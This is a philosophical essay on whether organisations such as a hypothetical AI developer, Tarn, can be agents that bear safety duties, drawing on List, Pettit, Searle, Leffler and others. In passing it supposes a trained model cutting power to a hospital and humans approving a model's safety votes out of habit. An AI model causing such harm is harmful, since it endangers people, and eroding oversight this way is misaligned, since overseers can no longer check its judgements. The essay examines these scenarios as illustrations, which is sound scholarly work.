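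French's structure identifies which decisions belong to Tarn but doesn't ensure that they are consistent. Suppose the organisation chart has the research department judge whether a capability is dangerous, the security department judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and the chief executive decide whether to halt. Research finds the capability dangerous, security finds the safeguards inadequate, and the chief executive, who thinks research is exaggerating, lets the run continue. Each decision is Tarn's by French's rules, but together they contradict Tarn's policy. This is the discursive dilemma without voting, and it is probably more common in companies than the committee version. Tarn needs someone whose job is to compare the three decisions and send one back for reconsideration.

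Deborah Tollefsen approaches the question from outside the company, drawing on Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an intentional agent if ascribing beliefs and aims to it helps us usefully predict what it does. Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance". List also applies Dennett's test to organisations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator takes the intentional stance when she expects Tarn to hurry its tests because it wants to be first to market and believes that a rival is close. She can make this prediction without knowing who at Tarn makes the decisions.

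The objection to this approach is that people can treat a group as an agent when it isn't one. A passer-by who sees strangers pulling a car out of a ditch will naturally say that the group wants the car back on the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that having intentions must involve more than being open to this sort of interpretation, and asks for an account of the group's internal structure. Tollefsen answers that the interpretation needs support from the rational unity that some organisations display. This makes her account more plausible but brings it closer to List and Pettit's.

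### A causal test

The interpretive approach leaves open how good the predictions have to be. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond published a mathematical criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (May 2026). They mainly worry that several simple AI systems might form a collective agent that nobody intended to build, but the criterion also applies to people.

It compares two causal models of the same situation. The low-level model contains every member's decision, and the high-level model has one decision for the whole group. One mapping, τ, translates low-level outcomes into high-level ones. Another, ω, translates changes in how the members work, such as a change in their preferences, into changes in how the group works. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if, for every change *y* that the translation covers:

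P(τ(outcome) in the low-level model after *y*) = P(outcome in the high-level model after ω(*y*))

Changing the members and then summarising the result gives the same predictions as making the corresponding change to the group directly. The group is a collective agent if its single decision in such a model is always the best available way to promote some goal, given everything else in the model. Any decision meets this test for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a *non-trivial* agent, whose behaviour must differ between at least two sets of circumstances.

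Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic aims only to predict the reward accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a one-step version of the system has a valid high-level model containing a single agent that does. So a whole can have an aim that none of its parts has, much as the committee reached a verdict to halt that most of its members opposed.

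They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and every citizen cares both about the country's own level and about the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the votes came out. They then tested how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels, compared with simply assuming that nothing had changed:

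| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves** (people report how much they value each outcome and pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| **Median** (the middle preference wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| **Random dictator** (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as a single agent removes about 95 per cent of the error under the first method and about 89 per cent under the second. Under random dictatorship, this approach does slightly worse than assuming no change. This fits List and Pettit's view that agency depends on the procedure as well as the members. But the poor result for random dictatorship may mean only that the researchers' neural network failed to learn a good translation, even if one exists.

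The criterion has other limits. The simulation assumes a particular formula for what citizens and countries want, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Some groups fail the test if rationality means best response but pass under another notion of rationality. The modeller also chooses the translation, with few restrictions, so two careful modellers could disagree about whether the same company is an agent. The test covers only behaviour, so a company could pass it without being able to consider whether its actions are right.

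One of their results is that, under certain technical assumptions, a group isn't a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule whatever changes elsewhere. A safety committee whose members only ever tick the same checklist would therefore not qualify, however consistent its verdicts were. It would also have to be able to respond when circumstances change what its decisions would achieve.

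### Is it only a way of speaking?

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought it "plainly metaphorical" to ascribe beliefs to groups. In a passage that List quotes, he says that when we call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-trade union laws, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. List concedes that this may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for deciding anything. But it is wrong about Tarn's committee, which judged that the run must halt when most of its members judged the opposite. List adds that social scientists can't explain what firms do without ascribing beliefs and aims to them.

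Tuomela is a subtler sceptic, who grants that groups have intentions but calls them agents only metaphorically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he traces an organised group's intentions, and even a degree of autonomy, to members who accept its goals, occupy its positions and maintain its system of authority. It's hard to see what such a group lacks that a literal agent has. If Tarn literally meets List's three conditions, it is literally an agent in List's sense. Tuomela could fairly reply that a definition that counts thermostats as agents is too broad to settle anything. The two sides could then agree on everything that happens at Tarn and disagree only about how much the word "agent" should imply.

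Ludwig offers the most thorough attempt to do without group agents. He holds that organisations act through representatives. When a spokeswoman announces that Tarn will halt the run, her announcement counts as Tarn's because the people concerned accept rules that give her this role. On his account, this does not require Tarn to have a mind of its own.

Pettit accepts part of this. If a group has merely authorised one person to decide for it, he thinks talk of the group's judgement is redundant, since we could talk about that person's judgement instead. He thinks the premise-based committee is different because no such person exists. But Ludwig can fully describe what happened on the day without such a person, in terms of three people voting, a rule that turns their votes into an instruction, and engineers who obey instructions of that kind.

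List would agree that Tarn can do nothing without its members, but he replies that a person can do nothing without a visual cortex, a cerebellum and muscles, and we still say that the person acted. He argues that the action would remain the person's even if some other agent did the cerebellum's work. The comparison shows that an agent can depend entirely on its parts, but not that Tarn is an agent, because many things with parts aren't. In its favour, the group-level description remains useful when the details change. A regulator who knows that Tarn halts runs when it judges them dangerous and badly protected can predict what it will do next year with a different committee. Ludwig can explain each halt separately, but he would have to mention the same pattern to explain why her prediction is right. If runs regularly continued after the committee had voted to halt them, there would be no pattern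 and little reason to say that Tarn had judged anything.

### Group agents without we-intentions

This account of how a group becomes an agent doesn't need Searle's we-intentions, because it starts from the general conditions of agency. List accepts that joint action may help a group agent to function, but he denies that joint action alone is enough to create one.

The committee at Tarn doesn't have to share an intention either. Ruth, Dev and Karin might each answer two questions honestly, collect a fee and go home without thinking of halting the run as something *we* do. The secretary works out the verdict, and engineers who have never met the committee carry it out because it is their job. Tuomela would object that an organisation exists only while its members collectively accept its goals and rules. But recognising a rule doesn't require cooperation, as Searle himself came to think. If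 Ines has a we-intention to halt the run, that may explain why she stays late to make sure nobody restarts it, but the committee could have reached its verdict without her.

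## What an organisation needs in order to bear a duty

A thermostat meets List's conditions for being an agent, but nobody thinks it has a duty to keep a room warm. If the room is cold, people complain to the landlord. So even if Tarn's committee gives the company judgements of its own, Tarn must meet some further condition before it can have a duty to halt the run.

List and Pettit ask what makes an agent fit to be held responsible for a choice. Pettit's version has three conditions:

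1. The agent faces a morally significant choice.
2. It can judge its options as right or wrong, and it has the evidence to do so.
3. It has the control it needs to act on its judgement.

Some Christian catechisms set much the same conditions for a serious sin: grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. List divides the conditions slightly differently, separating the capacity for moral judgement from access to information, and he considers his conditions sufficient as well as necessary.

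These conditions for deserving praise or blame also matter for duty, because it makes little sense to require something of an agent that could never recognise the requirement or act on it. Duty and blame differ mainly when the agent lacks information, since ignorance can excuse a failure without removing the duty. If Tarn doesn't know what its model can do, it may have had a duty to find out.

### The three conditions at Tarn

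Tarn faces a morally significant choice for as long as it could stop training a model that can attack a power grid, even if nobody suggests stopping. Similarly, a driver who hasn't noticed a red light still has a choice about stopping. Tarn would face no such choice if a court had already ordered the data centre to cut the power.

To judge the choice, Tarn needs a procedure for considering whether continuing is acceptable as well as whether it is profitable. The committee of Ruth, Dev and Karin provides one, as long as it receives the test results. List thinks a company is at least as well placed as any individual to gather and process information about the harm it may do. Tarn, for example, can employ a team to look for dangerous capabilities.

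But the team's findings might sit in a folder that no committee member opens. Several employees would then know that the model is dangerous, without this knowledge affecting what Tarn decides. It would be odd if that excused Tarn, and on List's account it doesn't, because he requires only "reasonable access" to the information, and the committee members could easily have opened the folder. Tarn would lack reasonable access if an outside laboratory had forged the results, or if no known test could have revealed the capability.

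The findings might instead reach the committee, but the committee might have to fill in a form that covers only cost and launch date, under rules that forbid it to consider anything else. Tarn would then have the information but be unable to treat it as a reason to halt, which is a defect in its capacity for moral judgement. If the defect were permanent, Tarn would fail the condition and, it seems, escape the duty, so a firm could avoid moral duties by designing itself badly.

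One reply is that a firm that could rewrite the form at its next meeting doesn't lack the capacity, since it can repair the defect once someone points it out. For firms that can't or won't repair it, List proposes that the law require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that their procedures make them fit to be held responsible, and refuse an operating licence to those that don't. Refusing a licence wouldn't give the badly designed firm a moral duty, but it would keep the firm from training the model.

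List holds that an agent has control only if it has alternatives and its own attitudes make the difference to what it does. A reflex or spasm doesn't count as the agent's choice. The corporate equivalent might be a run that ends because of a power cut, rather than because the committee voted an hour earlier to halt it. Tarn has control if its engineers normally carry out the committee's decisions. One engineer who secretly restarts a job doesn't destroy that control, because Tarn can revoke her access and stop the job again. Tarn would permanently lose control of the finished model if it let anyone download it, because the committee couldn't recall the copies. Any duty to prevent harm from those copies therefore has to apply before publication.

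### Do companies have the same duties as people?

An organisation that meets all three conditions may have the same range of duties as a person in its position would. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) argue for this view in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*. They consider six kinds of duty: to keep promises, to avoid causing harm, to help those in need, to put right past wrongs, to give up benefits from injustice, and to favour those one is close to. They claim that group agents can have all six, and that these duties weigh as heavily in what a group ought to do overall as they would for a person. They call this parity.

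Their method is to ask what each kind of duty requires of whoever bears it. Some groups will fail to meet a requirement, but so will some people. If a person can fail in the same way, the group doesn't fail *because* it is a group.

Promising, for instance, requires the ability to make utterances. Collins and Lawford-Smith think a group makes an utterance in two steps. First, its decision procedure commits it to something and assigns someone to announce the commitment. Then that person announces it, acting within her role and partly because of the group's decision. If Tarn's board adopts the safety policy and the head of communications publishes it on the board's instructions, Tarn has made a promise. If the chief executive invents a commitment on stage at a conference, whether Tarn has promised anything depends on what his role allows him to decide.

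Whoever makes a promise must also still exist when the time comes to keep it. If a larger company bought Tarn a month after the policy appeared, it might be unclear whether the organisation that made the promise still existed. Collins and Lawford-Smith borrow two tests from debates about personal identity. One is whether the later group still has the earlier group's beliefs, aims and decisions, except where its procedure has replaced them. The other is whether enough members have stayed on from one time to the next, although all may eventually leave. Mergers and splits make both tests hard to apply. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that the same puzzles arise for people, though less often.

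That is enough for parity as they define it, but the difference in frequency matters in practice. People almost never divide in two, so we can usually ignore the possibility when we rely on someone's promise. But a developer can transfer its models to a new company in an afternoon. If the new company counts as a different agent, the old promises may bind only a company that no longer has the models, though the new owner would still have the duty not to cause harm.

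Parity of strength faces two opposite objections. The first is that organisations' moral duties are less demanding because people set organisations up for a purpose. Peter Singer, for example, says that an art gallery would breach its founding purpose if it spent its funds on the global poor. By similar reasoning, an oil company could not have a duty to switch to green energy. The second objection is that organisations' duties can be more demanding, since a company feels no despair or loss when it gives up its central aim. Collins and Lawford-Smith reject both objections. The appeal to purpose is particularly weak against a safety duty, because a charter to train AI models does not authorise a company to endanger the grid.

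Their argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that anything which plays the role of beliefs and desires in producing decisions is enough for agency, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks that real beliefs require a conscious mind. The second is that an organisation can respond to moral reasons, because its members recognise such reasons and can design a procedure that accounts for them. This is plausible for Tarn, whose engineers can see why a blackout in a hospital would be bad. Finally, they discuss only duties to *act*, not duties to think or feel, and they admit that this could cause trouble. If a person in some situation ought to feel remorse and a company can't, the company might have to do something instead, and then the two would have different duties to act.

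### Must a company feel anything?

Most philosophers who believe in group agents accept that companies aren't conscious. Many other people see this as a decisive reason to deny that companies have moral duties. A being that has never felt pain or fear may be able to follow the rule "don't cause blackouts", but it probably doesn't understand what is bad about them.

Some philosophers have made arguments about robots that apply just as well to companies. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, report Raffaele Rodogno's view that having certain moral feelings is part of understanding what it means for something to be wrong. They also report Robert Sparrow's view that holding something responsible makes sense only if one could reward or punish it, and that a thing that cannot suffer is hard to punish.

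A company has an answer to Rodogno that a robot may lack, because its members have moral feelings. An engineer horrified by the thought of a hospital losing power can raise this with the committee. Tarn then needs to give her concern the right weight, which it can do without being horrified itself. Sparrow's point is harder to answer completely. List suggests fines and restrictions on a company's operations as corporate punishments, and these can change what a company does. But if only shareholders and staff suffer from them, they may not punish the company itself.

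Leffler gives the objection a different form in *Zombies Incorporated*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Leffler thinks that companies resemble zombies, since they imitate agents with minds but there is nothing it is like to be one. His argument begins with how we may treat them:

1. If something is a *standard agent*, meaning that it has the same type of psychology as a human being, we owe it an important type of moral concern.
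2. We don't owe companies that type of concern.
3. So companies are not standard agents.

He supports the second premise with cases. In one, a president has to settle a dispute over a 5 per cent wage rise. Granting the rise would satisfy the workers' desires just as much as refusing it would satisfy the companies' desire to invest, and nothing else important depends on the decision. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires matter more. He also thinks we may shut down a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, but may not kill a motorist who does as much damage. He concludes that the best explanation of the difference is that companies have no experiences.

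The cases are convincing, but they concern what people owe to companies. They don't show whether companies can owe anything to people, and Leffler himself says that his argument leaves companies' status as moral agents "mostly untouched". He allows that a company might have working equivalents of the abilities that responsibility requires, but doubts that many existing companies do. We might still have reason to blame a company that lacks them, as parents blame a small child who couldn't have known better, in the hope that it will do better next time. He calls this "bluffing".

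Leffler also makes the stronger claim that companies have no mental states at all, because the owner of a mental state must be able to experience it. This seems to conflict with his concession. If Tarn can't believe that the safeguards are inadequate, it is hard to see how it can judge that continuing would be wrong. If an unexperienced equivalent of that judgement is enough for a moral duty, then Tarn's lack of "real" mental states makes no difference to whether it has that duty. People who reject group duties because groups aren't conscious need to explain why the equivalent isn't enough.

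### Kant without feelings

The philosopher Kendy Hess thinks it is enough. She argues that companies can be moral agents of the kind Immanuel Kant described, even though they aren't conscious. For Kant, a moral agent acts on principles that it could will everyone to follow, and treats people as ends and never merely as means. Suppose Tarn is considering the principle "continue a dangerous run whenever a rival is close behind". Its committee can ask what would happen if every developer adopted that principle, and see that each would give the others a reason to continue. It can then reject the principle and write a different one into Tarn's policy. The committee can do all of this by following a procedure that doesn't depend on whether the company feels anything.

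Kant's theory suits companies better than most moral theories do because he didn't think that sympathy gives an action its moral worth. But he did think that moral agents act out of respect for the moral law, and he described this respect as a feeling, though one that reason produces. Hess's defenders have to say that respect matters for its function, which is to give moral principles priority over other aims. That is a reasonable reading for deciding who has duties, though it departs from Kant's own description.

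Guilt can be treated in a similar way. It normally leads people to admit what they did, make amends and avoid doing it again. Gunnar Björnsson and Hess have argued that companies can have equivalents of such attitudes. Tarn would show something like guilt if it disclosed that it had wrongly continued a run, compensated those affected and changed its rules before anyone forced it to. Stephanie Collins goes further, proposing that a company can experience moral emotions through its members. Leffler replies that harsh treatment of companies would then matter as much as harsh treatment of people, which it doesn't. People do worry when a company closes, but they seem to worry about its staff rather than the company itself, so Collins's proposal isn't needed to explain their concern.

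### Can you have it out with a company?

Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, start from the practice of blaming. On their account, a moral agent is something that can take part in a certain kind of conversation. Others must be able to feel attitudes such as resentment towards it and start a dialogue by expressing them, and it must recognise their authority to make claims on it. A hurricane doesn't qualify because it can't respond to someone who is furious with it for destroying their house.

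Morrison and colleagues use the example of United Airlines, which had David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, forcibly removed from a plane on 9 April 2017. The removal seriously injured him, and the airline at first tried to blame him. On 10 April, Twitter users mentioned the airline's account 1.2 million times, eleven times as often as on the day in March when it barred two girls for wearing leggings. Morrison and colleagues think the most striking thing about the case is how strongly people reacted to the airline's denial of responsibility. People expected a proper answer from United, as they would from a person.

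This suggests a practical test for Tarn. The hospital might write to complain that the run puts its patients at risk. Tarn would pass if its procedures required the committee to consider the complaint on its merits and allowed it to change the decision. Sending a standard reply wouldn't be enough, nor would passing the letter to the committee as a warning about publicity, because neither response treats the hospital as entitled to an answer. Morrison and colleagues don't claim that any actual company passes.

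The anger at United doesn't prove that it was a moral agent, since people also get angry with printers. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. Sentences that ascribed intentions or beliefs to the company sounded natural, while sentences such as "Acme Corporation is now experiencing great joy" sounded odd. People apparently find it easy to think of something as having aims without feelings, which is how List and Pettit describe companies. But the result settles very little. Participants may only have been judging which sentences were familiar, since companies often announce their intentions and seldom report joy. Some may also have understood "Acme intends" as a remark about its managers. Even if everybody believed that companies have intentions and no feelings, that belief could be wrong. The experiment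 also didn't test whether intentions without feelings are enough for a duty.

### Whose values are they?

Hakli and Mäkelä raise a problem that would remain even if companies were conscious. They think responsibility requires autonomy, meaning some control over one's own values, and that a collective agent doesn't have it. People create an organisation for a purpose of their own, and this purpose becomes the core of its values. They also design the procedure by which it reflects on what to do. The organisation can act only through its members, who each remain in control of their own actions. So it would be unfair to hold the organisation responsible in its own right.

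This argument can account for the committee whose verdict most of its members reject. The members wanted a procedure that could overrule their opinions, because they saw an advantage in consistency. The gap between Tarn's judgement and theirs therefore results from a procedure they chose.

But "the members" probably don't have the control that the argument attributes to them. Ruth didn't design the committee. She took a job on it, and she will probably leave before it changes much. The engineers who carry out its verdicts can each refuse, but none can choose Tarn's aims. In a long-lived organisation, most members inherit purposes and procedures that other people set up, and changing them usually requires going through the organisation's own procedures. The argument works better for a subsidiary whose board signs whatever the parent company sends it. Such a subsidiary has no real say over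 its values, so it makes sense to look for the duty in the parent.

The argument for robots has to be different, since some can operate for long periods without anyone controlling them. Hakli and Mäkelä borrow one from Alfred Mele, who thinks autonomy depends on how a person came to have her values. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Afterwards the two think alike in every relevant respect, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are like Beth, because engineers have to give a robot some goal before it can do or learn anything, and the robot can't get rid of that goal by reflecting on it. They conclude that even a robot with consciousness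 and emotions would not be responsible for what it did.

Beth may well deserve less credit for her long hours, but she presumably still has a duty to mark her students' essays fairly and not to run anyone over on her way to work. If so, a lack of autonomy can reduce the praise or blame an agent deserves without removing its duties. The objection is then a much weaker reason to deny that organisations have safety duties, though it may still be a good reason to be careful about blaming them.

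### Companies and AI systems

List sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated future robot couldn't meet his conditions for responsibility. Like companies, AI systems are made by people, aren't human beings, and can outdo an individual at some mental tasks. Both can also cause harm for which no individual seems sufficiently to blame.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List made a policy proposal similar to his licensing proposal for companies. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* quotes him as saying that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built it to function as a moral agent, or someone else has agreed to take on liability for what it does, or both. For example, the developer of a system that runs part of the grid might agree in advance to be liable for the system's mistakes.

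Comparing machines with companies discourages double standards. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines can be morally responsible if companies, which aren't human either, can be. If Tarn's judgements count even though Tarn doesn't experience them, a critic can't rule out a machine merely because it feels nothing. But the comparison doesn't extend to where moral judgement comes from. The best reason to believe that Tarn can respond to moral reasons is that its members already can, and an AI system has no members. Its developers have to build or train the capacity into it, and the example of companies can't show whether they have succeeded.

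A company also differs from an AI system in control, because it can't act without people who could refuse. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this dependence on human members makes a collective unfit to be held responsible. But it also gives a company a safeguard that an AI system running on its own lacks, since an engineer at Tarn may refuse to restart a dangerous run even after the committee has approved it.

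The liability half of List's proposal has also been criticised. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* argues that requiring an AI system to function as a moral agent is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that a transfer agreement isn't enough by itself. If Tarn agrees to answer for a model's mistakes, the agreement is fair only if Tarn is already the sort of body that can properly bear such responsibility. General principles about groups would then settle whether Tarn can be held responsible, and AI would need no special rule.

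The line between the two is also becoming harder to draw because organisations use AI systems to make decisions. Some philosophers think that people and machines can form a "hybrid" agent, in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either. Suppose Tarn replaces Karin with a model that reads the test results and votes on the safeguards. Ruth and Dev can still ask why it voted as it did, check its vote against the test results and overrule it, so Tarn can still judge whether to halt. If they can no longer check its votes but approve them out of habit, Tarn's capacity to judge the safeguards depends on the model's capacity to do so, and nobody at Tarn would know whether the model has that capacity.

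## Whether we-intentions and organisational duty-bearers are ad hoc

To the usual picture of individual people with their own intentions, Searle adds we-intentions as a basic kind of intention, and List adds agents made up of people. Each addition solves a problem its proponent cares about, so a sceptic may suspect that he invented it for that purpose.

A posit is ad hoc if it is introduced only to save a claim from difficulty and has no independent support or further explanatory use. Urbain Le Verrier proposed two planets to reconcile Newton's theory with observed orbits, and only one gained independent support. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from the theory, so he proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune near the predicted spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain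 a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Le Verrier did much the same thing both times, so there is nothing wrong with proposing something new to solve a problem. What matters is how one can answer two further questions:

1. Is there evidence for the posit apart from the cases that led people to propose it?
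2. Does it explain anything else?

Gold and Harbour use a similar standard to compare theories of collective intention. They prefer a theory whose basic notions help explain many kinds of data over one that covers only some of the data and raises false expectations about the rest. A posit that fails this standard may still be real, but we have no good reason to believe in it.

### A label for the problem

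Almost everyone in this debate accepts that when Ines and Omar halt a run together, each has some intention that people acting alone lack. Searle also claims that this intention is of a primitive kind, and only this second claim could be ad hoc.

Two of Searle's critics give grounds for calling we-intentions ad hoc. Ludwig complains that a special mode of intending "seems more to label a problem than to solve it". If we ask how Ines's intention differs from an ordinary one and are told only that it is a we-intention, we have learned nothing. Ludwig is criticising a simpler view than Searle's, but he thinks the complaint also applies to Searle if, as he suspects, Searle's formula is wrong even about one person firing a gun. Miller adds that we-intentions of Searle's kind are unnecessary because collective ends can explain the same things.

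The charge is that Searle named whatever his rivals had failed to explain and then declared it basic. The suspicion is reasonable because he reached his view largely by elimination. Tuomela's analysis, as Searle read it, couldn't exclude the selfish business graduates, so Searle concluded that the missing ingredient was primitive. He needs independent evidence to answer the charge.

### Do languages have a word for it?

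Gold and Harbour looked for such evidence in grammar and vocabulary. They assume that the simplest concepts from which languages build their pronouns are also available to the parts of the mind that plan actions. In some languages, the word for "we" visibly contains the word for "I":

| Language | "I" | "We" | Added element |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandarin** | wǒ | wǒmen | an ending also found in the word for "students" |
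| **Vietnamese** | tôi | chúng tôi | a plural marker also used to turn "he" or "she" into "they" |
| **Miskitu** (Nicaragua) | yang | yang nani | a plural marker also used for horses |
| **Japanese** | watashi | watashitachi | an element meaning roughly "and my group" |

In one survey, 15 per cent of the languages sampled formed "we" by adding a plural marker to "I". Gold and Harbour know of no language that does the reverse and forms "I" by adding something to "we", although some languages do form singular nouns from plural ones. Welsh speakers, for example, add an ending to *moch*, "pigs", to get *mochyn*, "a pig".

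The English word "we" could be built from "I" without containing it, just as "went" is the past tense of "go" without containing "go". There are signs that "we" is the more complex notion even in languages where, as in English, it doesn't contain "I". For example, some Romanian speakers accept a sentence of the form "giving you me" but reject "giving you us". A common theory is that this construction has room for only a limited number of grammatical features, and "us" has one more than "me" because speakers have to mark it as plural.

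The evidence from vocabulary bears more directly on Searle's claim. "We ran the race" can describe a marathon, which each of us ran separately, or a relay, in which one runner's failure would have ruined it for everybody. A special "we" for the relay would often be useful, but large surveys have found no language that has one. Gold and Harbour also know of no language with a special way to express joint intention. English speakers can add "together", but the word doesn't imply intention, since shoes can lie together at the top of the stairs. Some languages do distinguish collective from separate action, but their speakers add the marker when people act separately.

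Gold and Harbour concede that someone could accept everything they say about pronouns and still hold that we-intentions are primitive. They also concede that no language marks team reasoning, the kind of reasoning they think produces collective intentions. They reply that this is to be expected, because languages never mark how a speaker arrived at a conclusion. That is fair, but grammar supports their theory less than it first appears to. The notion of a group they find in pronouns is just that of several people, whereas a team reasoner has to think of several people as a unit with a goal. They say the difference comes from making those people the subject of the reasoning, but nothing in the pronouns confirms this.

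Gold and Harbour's evidence counts against Searle only if, by "primitive", he means that we-intentions are innate building blocks of thought, on a par with the concept "I". He may instead mean that the collective intention comes first in an explanation, as when two cooks' intention to make a sauce explains why one of them intends to stir. Gold and Harbour would agree with that. Or he may mean that acting together has a distinctive feel, which they can also accept, because the feeling could come from having reasoned as a team.

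### What children and chimpanzees can show

Searle probably does mean that collective intentionality is innate, since in 1995 he called it "biologically primitive". Research on young children and other animals, much of it by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, may therefore be more relevant than pronouns.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) summarises Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved. About two million years ago, a change in their surroundings forced early humans to hunt together or starve. They developed the ability to pursue a goal with a partner, where each had a role and knew that the other knew what they were trying to do. About 150,000 years ago, as groups grew too large for all their members to know one another, people began to coordinate with strangers through shared conventions.

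Chimpanzees, on this account, never developed even the ability to share a goal with a partner. They hunt monkeys in groups, but each one wants the monkey for itself. When they catch one, they all try to grab it, and the strongest usually gets the most. If this is right, hunting chimpanzees are more like Searle's people running to the same shelter than like his dancers, although Gold and Harbour note that primatologists disagree about this account. Searle thinks that hyenas hunting in a pack have collective intentionality. But if our closest relatives can hunt in groups without it, group hunting alone doesn't show that hyenas have it.

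The evidence from children helps his case more. In the puzzle experiments by Gräfenhain and colleagues, three-year-olds who had agreed to play with the puppet were more likely to wait for and help her than those who only played next to her. The psychologists were studying commitment, not defending a theory of we-intentions, so their results are independent evidence that children treat playing together differently from playing side by side.

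Every account of acting together would lead us to expect this result, so it doesn't favour Searle's. A child who shares an intention with the puppet in Bratman's sense has a reason to help it, and so does a child who, as Gilbert would say, thinks she owes the puppet something. The experiment supports the existence of a capacity that all sides accept, but it doesn't show that the capacity is primitive.

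The children's age may help Searle a little. Children usually start to pass the standard tests for understanding false beliefs at around four, so three-year-olds probably don't have all the layers of belief about belief that Bratman's common knowledge seems to require. They presumably manage with something simpler, but it doesn't have to be a special kind of intention. A child might just think of herself and the puppet as "us" and wonder what "we" are going to do next.

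Even if the capacity for we-intentions is innate, it may still be analysable. Walking comes naturally, yet physiologists can explain it in terms of muscles, balance and reflexes. Evolution might likewise have produced a capacity for joint action by combining simpler abilities, such as recognising goals and caring about a partner's success. So a we-intention could be biologically primitive, in that nobody has to teach it, and still be reducible, which Searle denies.

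### Police officers and five-dollar bills

It would also help to answer the charge that we-intentions are ad hoc if they explained something besides joint action, and Searle's theory of institutions is the obvious candidate for such an explanation. He argues that a police officer can arrest people, and the owner of a five-dollar bill can exchange it for goods, because a community collectively accepts that they have these powers. A log needs roughly the right size and shape to serve as a bench, but nothing about the paper in a banknote makes it worth five dollars. Searle says that the officer and the banknote have a *status function*, which brings rights and duties with it. Similarly, a regulator's inspector could demand Tarn's test results because people accept that inspectors have this power.

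This would be an impressive use for the posit, but Miller objects that Searle hasn't shown how rights and duties follow from a function, even a collectively imposed one. He points out that Searle's own examples include social animals that use tools. The animals may all treat a stick as a tool without any of them gaining a right to it. Something else has to explain why the inspector has a right to the results and isn't merely someone people usually obey.

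Searle weakened the explanation when he accepted that people can recognise an institution together without cooperating. If the inspector's authority needs only this kind of recognition, irreducible we-intentions lose their most important further use.

The charge that the primitive we-intention is ad hoc therefore mostly succeeds on present evidence. The main support for the we-intention is still the difficulty of analysing cooperation in other terms, which led Searle to propose it. This could change if, for example, psychologists found people who cooperate normally but can't think of themselves and others as a group. An investigator at Tarn can still ask whether Ines and Omar intended to halt the run together, because that question doesn't depend on whether their intentions are primitive.

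### When the blame doesn't add up

Arguments that organisations are separate duty-bearers often start from a responsibility deficit, in which the blame that individuals deserve seems smaller than the wrong done. *Responsibility Gaps* quotes Pettit, who compares this to a deficit in the moral "accounting books".

Suppose that Tarn lets a dangerous run continue and the resulting model cuts off a hospital's electricity. The engineer who ran the tests reported the results honestly, but didn't check that anyone had read them. Her manager passed them on a day late. The person who wrote the safety policy had copied its structure from other firms and didn't notice that it gave nobody the job of halting a run. Each of them was slightly careless, and patients died. The deficit argument then runs as follows:

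1. Letting the run continue was a serious wrong, for which somebody deserves serious blame.
2. The blame that the individuals deserve falls well short of this, even when we add it all together.
3. So somebody or something besides the individuals deserves the rest.
4. The only plausible candidate is Tarn.

Joel Feinberg had already allowed for this conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, he distinguished four arrangements, one of which is a fault that belongs to the group itself and doesn't pass to each of its members. This arrangement has caused much more debate than the other three.

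The argument is about blame, so it needs another step to establish a duty. Collins compares three statements, that nineteenth-century industrialists affected global warming, that the fossil fuel lobby is to blame for it, and that BP has an obligation to clean up its oil spill. Only the statement about BP implies that anybody still has to do something. But one can make a similar argument for duties. Someone ought to compensate the hospital, and if no employee did enough harm to owe it compensation, the duty seems to belong to Tarn.

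The philosopher David Copp has a related argument that doesn't involve adding up amounts of blame. He thinks a group can be at fault, or have a duty, when no member is at fault or has that duty. In particular, a group may have a duty all things considered, while something more important outweighs each member's duty to do their part. Suppose Tarn has to halt a run tonight, and only Ines and Omar can do it. But Ines has to take her son to hospital, and Omar is rescuing his father from a flooded house. Both are right to put their families first, but it still seems that Tarn ought to halt the run. If so, Tarn has a duty all things considered that neither of them has. And if only agents can have duties, Tarn must be an agent.

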